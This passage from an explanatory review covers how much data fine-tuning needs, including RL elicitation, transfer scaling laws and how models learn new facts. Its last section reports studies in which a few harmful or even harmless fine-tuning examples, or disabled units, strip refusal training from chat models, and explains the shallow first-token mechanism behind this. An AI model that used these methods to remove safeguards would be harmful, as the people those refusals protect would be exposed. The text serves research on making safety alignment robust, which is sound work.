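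It is less clear what the model gains in the tail. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that it may be learning to reason better or learning to apply reasoning it already had, and counting errors can't distinguish the two. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who measure task complexity as program length, think the disagreement arises partly because "knowledge" and "capabilities" were left undefined in the original hypothesis.

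### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

In reinforcement learning the model has to find the solutions itself, so there is a real question whether it can end up with skills it didn't start with. Researchers usually examine this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p each time,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

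On a hypothetical test of two problems, the base model solves each one 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and the second never. Pass@1, the average score on a single attempt, rises from 2 to 45 per cent. But pass@256 falls from 99 to 50 per cent, because the base model would almost certainly solve both problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model can solve only the first.

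Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell. They concluded that current methods make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve but narrow the range of problems it can solve.

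At large k, a model may reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For five of the six AIME problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

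The main reply is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025), the best-known version of this argument, holds that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues leave the possibility open. When they raised the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, though the base model still overtook the trained one. Their falling pass@256 curve suggests that more of the same training would not help, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that longer runs with more varied problems or better exploration would.

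Another reply, from *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), is that models learn new skills by combining old ones. Suppose a task has five steps and the base model gets each right 10 per cent of the time, independently. It completes the whole task once in 100,000 attempts on average, so even pass@1,000 is about 1 per cent. If training on shorter tasks raises each step to 90 per cent, the model completes the full task about 59 per cent of the time. Part of the dispute is about whether to call this a new skill or greater reliability at five old ones.

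The experiments by Zhang and colleagues count against the simplest version of each side. If reinforcement learning only strengthened the base model's existing preferences, strengthening them directly should work as well. They tested this with *power sampling*, under which a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, far below the trained version's 84.4 per cent, and gave no consistent gain on the AIME. The sampling method may be partly to blame, since it also made more of the AIME answers end in repetition.

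They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the AIME gain. The base model could evidently write the rest of the answer well enough once the trained model had supplied those tokens. Still, 4 per cent of an average answer is about 250 tokens, which is a lot of help. The mixed system also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model, so a model can get most of the gain in reliability without losing as much of the range of problems it can solve.

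Yue and colleagues found that *distillation*, which means fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, did expand the range of problems a model could solve. Both s1 and LIMO used solutions from stronger models, so some of their gains could come from teaching the model new abilities, although Muennighoff and colleagues say that s1's training "just activates" an ability already present. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested was trained on DeepSeek's much larger dataset, so their result may not apply to 1,000 examples. Comparing pass@k before and after training on the s1 or LIMO data would help show whether the training expanded what the model could solve.

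### Leaked problems and empty rewards

Memorization might also explain gains from small datasets. If the pretraining corpus contained a benchmark's problems and solutions, a little fine-tuning could help the model recall them. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with their tests, but this can't undo any exposure during pretraining.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from Ye and colleagues, who built tests from recent Chinese examinations. Fine-tuning raised their model's score on problems from the 2024 national high-school league from 27.3 to 75.4 per cent, even though the fine-tuning data contained no Chinese. Memory of older English-language benchmarks is unlikely to explain that gain.

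The single-problem results are less certain. Training on one problem raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from 12.1 to 23.8 per cent on AIME 2024, but only from 6.7 to 10.8 per cent on AIME 2025, an exam set months after the model's release. Leaked 2024 problems in the model's training data could explain the difference, but so could a harder 2025 exam. The 2025 gain of about four points is also little more than one problem on a 30-problem test.

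Another objection is that some of these gains appear even when the reward contains no useful information. Wang and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on the sail problem, changing which answer was marked "correct" from run to run, and also trained it with no reward. The table gives each run's best score on each test.

| Training signal | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 36.0 | 6.7 |
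| Every part of the training signal switched off | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Reward for 12.8, nearly right | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Reward for 4, wrong but sometimes guessed | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| Reward for 929725, an answer the model practically never gives | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| No reward, only pressure towards more varied output | 63.4 | 8.8 |

The second row shows how much a score can rise just from picking the best of many measurements. On MATH500, training without any reward raised the score by 27.4 points, about 70 per cent of the 38.8 points gained with the nearly correct answer. On the harder AIME, it gave only about a fifth of the corresponding gain. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the MATH500 improvement to the model fixing the format of its answers, and found that these fixes also account for a large part of the gain from the full training set.

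These results support the view that the model already had the ability, since a meaningless reward can't teach mathematics. They also make the "one example" figure less impressive, because most of the MATH500 gain required no correct example. A study that reports a small data requirement should therefore include a control run with a meaningless reward.

### What predicts a small data requirement

The strength of the starting model is the best-supported predictor. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models of the same size and design on the same 817 examples. The newer one, whose pretraining data included more and better mathematics and code, scored 57.1 per cent on AIME 2024, while the older one scored 10.0 per cent. These are final scores, so some of the gap probably existed before fine-tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues found that better base models stayed ahead at every dataset size.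 In the single-problem experiments, a Llama model gained only 5.0 points on MATH500 from one problem and 2.4 points from 1,209, so a larger dataset did not make up for the weaker start.

The choice of examples also matters, but people's judgements of quality appear to be an unreliable guide to what a given model will learn from. Training on a random 1,000 examples from the s1 pool gave 36.7 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0 for the selected 1,000. Ye and colleagues graded solutions to 500 problems on five levels of quality, and training on the best level scored about 15 points higher than training on the worst. Fine-tuning the same model on 100,000 less carefully chosen solutions lowered its AIME score from 16.5 to 6.5 per cent. Yet Muennighoff and colleagues' grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the s1 solutions correct, so how a solution proceeds may matter more than its final answer.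 *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) reports one comparison in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 68.8 per cent across four tests when trained on data the paper labels low quality, and 61.6 when trained on the LIMO data.

A small dataset should also be more likely to work when the task resembles the model's pretraining data, but the evidence for this is less direct. The two Qwen models differed in general strength as well as in how much mathematics their pretraining included, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Ye and colleagues found that training on 500 past AIME problems gave a score 16 points higher on AIME 2024 than training on 500 easy problems. They attribute the gain to the problems' difficulty, but past AIME problems also resemble the test. The harder set gave the best MATH500 score too, which suggests that resemblance is only part of the reason.

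An evaluator can check one condition for reinforcement learning, that the base model sometimes succeeds at the task, by giving it many attempts before training and counting the successes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model almost never earned a reward on the two training problems that helped least, because one had a wrong answer attached and the other was too hard. These problems raised the MATH500 score by 18 and 9 points, while nearly all the others raised it by about 30 or more.

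## Teaching facts and skills the model never learned

A model that never solves a problem, even in thousands of attempts, may lack a fact or skill it needs, in which case the training data has to supply it. The amount of data required depends mainly on whether the missing material follows a pattern.

Each of the 18,961 entries in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms, has a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (poor coordination). Even if a model already had the full list of codes and lacked only the pairings, it would need about 14 bits for each pairing (the base-2 logarithm of 18,961), or about 11,400 bits for 800 pairings. Learning 799 of them barely helps with the last, so the training data has to include all 800, and teaching twice as many takes about twice as much data.

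A Caesar cipher, by contrast, shifts every letter by the same number of places. There are only 25 possible shifts, so the key holds less than 5 bits, and seeing "cat" become "fdw" is enough to find it. A model that already knows how such ciphers work can then decode any message. A model that doesn't would need more examples, but the number would not grow with the number of messages it had to decode later.

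### How much data pretraining replaces

Most new subjects fall between these two cases, and pretraining on related material reduces the data they need. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the saving for Python code. They trained some models on Python alone and others on English text followed by Python. The *effective data transferred* is the extra Python that a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to reach the same loss as the pretrained one. When fine-tuning data was scarce, it followed a power law:

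D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters.
- D_F is the fine-tuning data, in characters.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions.
- k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. For English to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, this gives

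D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

By the formula, English pretraining was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the fine-tuning set contained. In the paper's plot of measured losses, the multiple for the same model and dataset is about 1,000, so the formula can be off by a factor of two.

With ten times as much Python, D_T rises only 1.5-fold and the multiple falls to about 72, so pretraining helps most when there is little fine-tuning data. Making the model ten times larger raises D_T 2.4-fold. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the original example, these values would raise D_T to about 546 million characters, nearly four times as much.

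The fit holds only when the fine-tuning set is at most a tenth of the data needed to bring a model close to its best possible loss. With far more data than that, small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, an effect Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. They tested only Python and measured only how well the models predicted the text of unseen code, so the formula doesn't give the number of examples a model needs to pass a test.

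Later studies changed both the formula and its constants. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds the amount of pretraining:

loss = (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is the lowest loss the model can reach, and the other letters are fitted constants (α and β are not the same as before). As p grows, the term with A shrinks towards zero but G stays, so G measures the part of the task that the model can learn only from fine-tuning data.

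*Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) instead adds a term for what the model has already learned about the task:

loss = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

D is the number of fine-tuning examples and D_l is the "pre-learned data size". If D_l is 100 and β is 0.5, the first 100 examples raise the denominator, D_l + D^β, from 100 to 110, which removes only 9 per cent of the reducible loss (the part above E). Halving the reducible loss takes 10,000 examples. A plain power law doesn't capture this slow start, and an evaluator who stopped at 100 examples might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning didn't work.

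Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation. They modelled the loss as

loss = A / (X^α × D^β) + E

where X is the model's size or another factor, such as the amount of pretraining. The data exponent β ranged from 0.015 to 0.15. At 0.15, halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times as much data. At 0.025, their figure for English–Chinese translation with low-rank adapters, it would take about a trillion times as much, so in practice more data barely helped. Full fine-tuning made better use of large datasets, while adapters were the better choice with a few thousand examples.

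The constants fitted to Python can't be assumed to hold for other tasks, and even the direction of an effect can change. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) refitted the 2021 formula to models of heart recordings and found a negative exponent for model size on all six tasks, meaning that pretraining saved more data for smaller models. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the general idea of counting pretraining as extra data, to estimate how far examples from one subject can replace examples from another.

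These formulas count unique data. Repeating data can strengthen only the facts it already contains, and it is less clear how much that helps. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared sets of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples and found that fresh examples lowered the loss while repeated passes did not. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite for long worked solutions. With the number of updates fixed, many passes over a few examples gave better scores on mathematics and science tests than fewer passes over more examples. The results may differ partly because the first study measured loss and the second measured test scores, and perhaps also because the worked solutions mostly drew out reasoning the models already had.

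### What happens when a model learns new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before training, they asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question with ten different prompts, and collected its most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

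The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its score on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known facts in its training set but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, but it recalled other facts less accurately. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the model trained only on unknown facts.

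| Test questions | At the best stopping point | After 50 passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Facts the model reliably knew before training | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Facts it did not know before training | 0.6 | 3.2 |

None of the test questions were in the training set. The last row therefore shows that learning one set of facts helped little with another. After learning thousands of new facts, the model could still answer almost none of the other questions it had originally failed.

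Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to give answers that its knowledge did not support. To test this, they took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and changed the answers for those facts to "I don't know". The model then answered only 56 to 59 per cent of questions, but its accuracy on those it answered stayed at 61.8 per cent throughout. With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent.

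They used a single model, but later work found the same pattern. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model learned the question-and-answer format in one or two passes and reached 93 per cent on held-out facts, then lost about 15 points as it learned new facts. The score did not drop when the researchers left out the unknown facts. Training a model long enough to teach it new facts can make it worse at what it already knew, and a test that covers only the new material won't show the loss.

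### Half-known facts

A model can have slight knowledge of a fact it seems not to know, and it learns such facts much faster than ones it doesn't know at all. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 800 of the symptom codes described above. They wrote each pairing of term and code in five ways and trained for 20 passes, so the model saw every fact 100 times. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one answer was right.

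They then measured how many passes the model took to first give the right code, using survival analysis, which medical statisticians normally use to study how long patients live. Overall, the share of correct codes rose from 2.8 to 71.9 per cent.

| | Some latent knowledge | No latent knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to learn a code | 2.9 passes | 11.4 passes |
| Fastest rate of learning | 21.1% of codes per pass | 9.7% of codes per pass |
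| Learned by pass 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |

At five versions per pass, that is about 15 exposures for a half-known code and 57 for an unknown one. The second figure is probably too low, because the model hadn't learned 30 per cent of the unknown codes when training stopped. Codes that had come up in at least 10 per cent of the samples took one pass on average.

Common terms might be both easier to learn and more likely to leave the model with latent knowledge, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often each term and code appears in medical papers and disease records. The hazard ratio for latent knowledge was still 2.72 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.98 to 3.73; the abstract gives 2.6). Among codes not yet learned, the model was about 2.7 times as likely to learn one in any given pass if it had latent knowledge of it, averaged over the run.

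They also trained the model on 400 codes from another catalogue, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. It gave the right code for 22 of these (5.8 per cent) after at least one of the 20 passes, which is a generous way to count. The model already had latent knowledge of most of these 22 codes. Of 43 Gene Ontology codes that it knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training. It was much less likely to lose codes that were in the training set.

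The exact speeds depend on the settings. The study used one model, one learning rate and low-rank adapters, and it cites earlier work in which runs of up to 100 passes taught nearly all the terms.

### One instruction or a hundred examples

The form of the data can matter as much as its quantity. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can learn a procedure from the rule alone, as a person can, instead of from many worked cases. They generated random Python functions for whole-number arithmetic, gave them invented names and asked models to work out the functions' results without seeing the code. No model could do this before training, since the functions were new.

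The training that worked best had two stages. In the first, the model trained on the code for 100 functions along with 30 worked examples of each, and so learned how code relates to results. In the second, it trained on the code for 100 other functions, with no worked examples. Qwen3-14B then answered 37 per cent of questions about the second set correctly. Training on one function's code was as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples of it.

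This ratio holds only under certain conditions. Models trained on just one of the two stages gained little or no ability to run the new functions. The researchers also had to vary the wording around each piece of code, and Python code worked better than English descriptions. Even then, the models were less reliable than when they had the code in the prompt.

The comparison also leaves out the 3,000 worked examples used in the first stage, which come to 30 per function when spread over 100 new functions. It is fair, because Cook and colleagues gave the models trained on worked examples the same first stage, but it measures only the data needed to add one more function to a model that is already prepared. Someone who wanted to teach a single function would save no data overall, because they would need the first stage too.

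Instructions can also fill gaps in a set of examples. In another experiment, the researchers taught GPT-4o new variants of classic ciphers using examples in which some shifts were much more common than others. The model did worse on the rare shifts. Training on code that implements the cipher made the model more consistent across shifts, and combining code with examples worked best.

Isolated facts offer no such saving, because no short instruction generates 800 arbitrary codes. The shortest description is more or less the list itself.

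### Predicting the amount before collecting it

The usual way to find out how much data a task needs is to collect a large dataset and fine-tune the model on larger and larger portions of it. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to estimate the amount from only 32 labelled examples.

The researchers first measured how performance changed with the amount of training data on 30 tasks, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 to 5,000 examples. The model's score before training was a poor predictor of how much data a task needed. It scored 20 per cent on a task about tracking shuffled objects and 25 per cent on one about the order of events. It could reach 95 per cent or more on both, but needed far less data for the task about events. Across all 30 tasks, the rank correlation between starting score and data efficiency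 was only −0.31.

Their method compares gradients instead. The gradient for an example is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. If two examples push the weights in similar directions, training on one should help with the other, so a few examples should teach much of the task. If the directions are unrelated, as one would expect for arbitrary facts, training on an example helps mainly with that example.

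The estimate has four steps:

1. Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and find the 10 per cent on which it is least confident.
2. Label 32 of these and compute the gradient for each.
3. Take the cosine similarity of every pair (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) and find the median, c.
4. Convert c into a predicted learning curve.

For the Llama model, the conversion is

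a = 0.545c + 0.310

n = 5,000^q, where q = y^(a/(1 − a))

Here a is the area under the learning curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when a task needs less data. The target y is the share of the possible improvement that the user wants, and n is the number of examples needed. "Possible improvement" means the gap between the untrained score and human-level performance, or the best score after fine-tuning if that is higher. The formulas give these estimates:

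| Median similarity, c | Examples for half the improvement | Examples for 90% of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 512 | 3,373 |
| 0.2 | 175 | 2,681 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 1,187 |

The similarity changes the amount of data needed to reach the first target by a factor of about 40, but the amount needed to reach the second by a factor of less than three. Even tasks that improve quickly at first need much more data to reach the second target.

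When Je and Raffel predicted each task from the other 29, their average error in a was 0.086, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for the simpler measures they tried. They call this an error of 8.6 per cent, but the error in the number of examples can be much larger. In the middle row of the table, a is 0.419, and moving it by 0.086 in either direction changes the first estimate from 175 examples to 67 or 414. That is accurate enough to choose between labelling a hundred examples and labelling thousands. To reach 90 per cent of human-level performance, users of the method would label about 700 more examples than necessary on average, compared with 2,600 more if they labelled all 5,000 from the start.

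The conversion has to be refitted for each model family, which requires first measuring full learning curves on a range of tasks. It also works badly when a model doesn't get near human performance within the budget. This happened on MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. Both require many separate facts, and even after 10,000 training examples the model remained below about 75 per cent of the human level. The method is therefore least reliable for tasks where the model has to learn the most from the training data.

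### Telling teaching from elicitation

The most useful test is probably to train a model on half of a set of facts and evaluate it on the other half. If the model already knew the facts and only needed to learn how to answer, its scores on both halves should improve. If it is learning the facts from the data, its score on the untrained half will hardly change, as happened with the gene codes.

This test can't distinguish a skill the model already had from a rule it learned during training, since both carry over to new questions. Sampling many answers before training can help. Even one correct answer in 50 tries is a sign of latent knowledge if a lucky guess is unlikely, which isn't the case on a four-option test. Signs that the model is learning something new are slow progress on the training examples, a loss of older knowledge during training, and an excess description length per example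 that rises before it falls. A comparison with a model trained on a filtered corpus is better still, if such a model exists.

Many real tasks combine new material with familiar parts. The random functions in *Programming by Backprop* were new but consisted of loops, comparisons and arithmetic that the models had seen many times. The models had to learn only how the pieces fitted together, which may be why a few lines of code could replace so many examples. They could also combine two functions they had learned separately when given a definition that ran one after the other. The smaller models managed this only when they could write out the intermediate steps, while GPT-4o had some success without them. An instruction that relied on unfamiliar operations would presumably help much less.

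A mixed task can also look like pure elicitation. Suppose a hospital wants a model to assign the hospital's own 600 billing codes to doctors' notes. The model can already interpret the notes, but its training data never included the codes. If ten common codes cover 40 per cent of the notes, a few dozen examples could raise its score from zero to nearly 40 per cent, and an evaluator might conclude that the model had already learned the codes before this training. The other 590 codes would still need at least one example each, and probably many more training passes. The evaluator could detect this by scoring common and rare codes separately, or by testing the model on codes left out of the training set.

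## Why refusal training gives way after few examples

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, usually by fine-tuning them on example refusals and then rewarding refusals in reinforcement learning. This *refusal training* leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, so further training only has to stop the model from refusing. Ten examples have been enough to do that, and ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can do it by accident.

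### A decision made in the first few words

Refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, according to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call this *shallow safety alignment*. The probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is a product of two parts:

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h)

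A model fully complies with a harmful request only if it starts to comply and then carries on, so making either step less likely reduces compliance. If it starts to comply with 60 per cent of harmful requests and carries on in 90 per cent of those cases, it fully complies with 54 per cent of them. If training cuts the first figure to 1 per cent, the model fully complies with fewer than 1 per cent, even though it is just as likely as before to carry on once it starts.

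Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base version, which had no refusal training, begin each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. The same opening cut the rate for Gemma-7B, a Google base model, from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Pretraining had evidently taught both models how a refusal continues. Conversely, when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time.

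They also compared the aligned and base models token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions:

D = Σ p(t) × log₂[p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) is the probability the aligned model gives to token t, q(t) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the aligned model gives 97 per cent to a token that opens a refusal and 3 per cent to one that opens an answer, while the base model gives them 10 and 90 per cent, the divergence is about 3.0 bits. The divergence is zero where the two models give the same probabilities. The measured divergence along harmful answers was much higher in the first few tokens than later.

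Training may end up this way for several reasons. People who refuse tend to do so at once, so the example refusals rarely start with half an answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a bad opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that common training methods penalise a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, which favours changing only a few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow.

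Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, treat refusal as close to a yes-or-no decision, where the model either fulfils the request or gives one of a few stock refusals. If so, a small part of the network might be enough to implement it. Disabling 1.3 per cent of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised its average rate of compliance with harmful prompts from 10 to 66 per cent, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell only from 58.3 to 56.9. Li and Kim acknowledge that refusal training may also make subtler changes that this description misses.

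### Early counts and newer models

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. *Shadow Alignment* (2023) reported that 100 examples raised the rate at which Llama-2-13B-Chat gave prohibited answers from 0 to 99.5 per cent. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reported that 340 examples removed GPT-4's protections with a success rate of up to 95 per cent.

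These figures are upper bounds on the number of examples needed. Fewer might also have worked, so the larger count for GPT-4 doesn't mean its refusals were harder to remove.

A 2024 study by Qi and colleagues helps explain why refusal training gives way so quickly. When a chat model trains on an answer it would normally refuse to give, its loss is highest on the first few tokens, because it assigns a high probability to a refusal there. Those tokens therefore produce the largest gradients, and the model's predictions for them change the most. In their experiment, six updates raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent.

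Newer open models have not done much better. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, the newest released in 2024, on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 100 harmful ones. Without a defence, attacks then succeeded on 96 to 99 per cent of test prompts. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, report that Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, had an average harmfulness score of 4.59 on a scale of 1 to 5 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 1.00 after fine-tuning on ordinary data.

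All of these open models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that it is an open question whether frontier models, the largest and most capable, lose refusals in the same way.

### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless instruction datasets also weakened a chat model's refusals, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones did. Later studies reported different effect sizes, partly because their training methods differed. Many companies assume that a chat model fine-tuned on their own data will still refuse what it refused before.

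Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on harmless examples from the Alpaca instruction set, either by changing all the weights or by training low-rank adapters. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model fulfilled and its score on MMLU, the test of 57 academic subjects.

| Model and method | Harmful requests fulfilled: before → 100 examples → 5,000 examples | MMLU: before → 100 examples → 5,000 examples |
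| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2 → 75.4 → 71.2 | 68.6 → 55.0 → 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapters | 6.2 → 2.4 → 44.8 | 68.6 → 68.2 → 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3 → 63.6 → 57.9 | 74.3 → 69.7 → 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adapters | 7.3 → 4.5 → 9.1 | 74.3 → 74.2 → 71.7 |

With adapters, training on 100 harmless examples did not weaken refusals in either of these models. When training could change every weight, the same number of examples removed most refusals, but it also weakened the models more generally. Llama's MMLU score fell by nearly 14 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it was little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The Qwen results better support the paper's claim that refusals are much more fragile than other abilities, because 100 examples lowered Qwen's score by fewer than five points.

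Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but the refusal signal no longer determines the output. When they decoded the model's intermediate layers, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal to comply grew earlier and became stronger. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result in models that process sound, where fine-tuning on harmless data suppressed refusals but did not stop the models from detecting harm.

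Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing, but the final layer's output almost completely determines the next token. Copying it therefore copies the decision itself and gives little evidence of where the model makes it. Starting replies with an apology also brought back many refusals, but Qi and colleagues had found the same result in base models, which had no refusal training to preserve.

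Ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to zero after the 100-example run, and 50 did so after the 5,000-example run. This suggests that the earlier refusal training had survived. Training a base model on the same ten examples would be a useful control, since a base model might also learn to refuse from very few.

Researchers have also not settled where in the network refusal happens. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights from aligned models into unaligned ones and found that refusals depended mainly on feed-forward layers, especially in the middle of the network, while Guo and colleagues point to the last layers. Both could be right if the middle layers determine whether the model refuses and fine-tuning overrides the result near the end of the network.

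### What in harmless data does the damage

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the cause was the content of the data or the process of training. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on each of two harmless datasets of 14,624 questions and answers. They trained each combination with five random seeds, which set things like the order of the examples, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested all 150 saved models, including those from the control runs described below, on 440 unsafe requests. Every combination of model and dataset fulfilled substantially more of these requests after fine-tuning.

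As a control, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model write its own answers to the same questions and then trained it on those. The harmfulness scores were much lower than with the original answers, and on one dataset the model became safer after the first pass. They conclude that the damage comes mainly from what is new in the data, either its content or its format.

The rise in harmfulness may have a simpler explanation. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained versions. If the researchers used those, the models had little refusal training to lose, and some of the rise could come from learning to answer questions at all. The control result fits this explanation too, because training a model on its own answers would teach it much less about answering questions.

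*Safety Offset Learning*, from October 2026, proposes a more specific cause. A chat model sometimes refuses a harmless question because it sounds dangerous. Training the model on an answer to that question teaches it to answer where it would have refused, and Wang and colleagues argue that this change can carry over to requests that really are dangerous. Training on a hospital's questions about overdoses might therefore weaken the model's refusals even if every answer were responsible.

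They tested the idea by training models on harmless questions with alarming words added, paired with the original harmless answers. When the words always came at the end, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94 per cent of these questions before training, and afterwards it still refused 95 per cent of harmful test requests. When the position of the words varied, it refused 91 per cent of the questions before training but only 31 per cent of the harmful requests afterwards. The model could learn to ignore words in a fixed position, but it couldn't do this when the position varied, so it apparently became less inclined to refuse in general.

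Removing the shortcut was not enough if the model had seldom refused the training questions beforehand. In a version where it had refused only 33 per cent of them, it failed to refuse 11 per cent of harmful requests after training. Wang and colleagues ran each condition with one random seed, so small differences between conditions mean little, but a gap between 5 and 69 per cent is hard to attribute to chance.

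A second experiment varied how often the model refused while keeping the subject matter and answers the same. The researchers wrote four versions of 100 harmless questions and trained a separate copy of the model on each version. Harmfulness is again scored from 1 to 5.

| Training questions refused beforehand | Harmfulness after training |
| --- | --- |
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
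| 88% | 2.03 |

The original questions gave a score of 1.00, about the same as before training. In the study's main comparison, three models also scored between 1.00 and 1.13 on the same test after training on ordinary harmless data. These results are compatible with the 75 per cent that Guo and colleagues found after 100 harmless examples, because Wang and colleagues used adapters in at least their 100-example runs, and Guo and colleagues also found no damage from 100 examples with adapters. A small amount of ordinary data therefore does little harm under gentle training, unless it repeatedly overrules the model's refusals.

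### Why there is no reliable minimum number of examples

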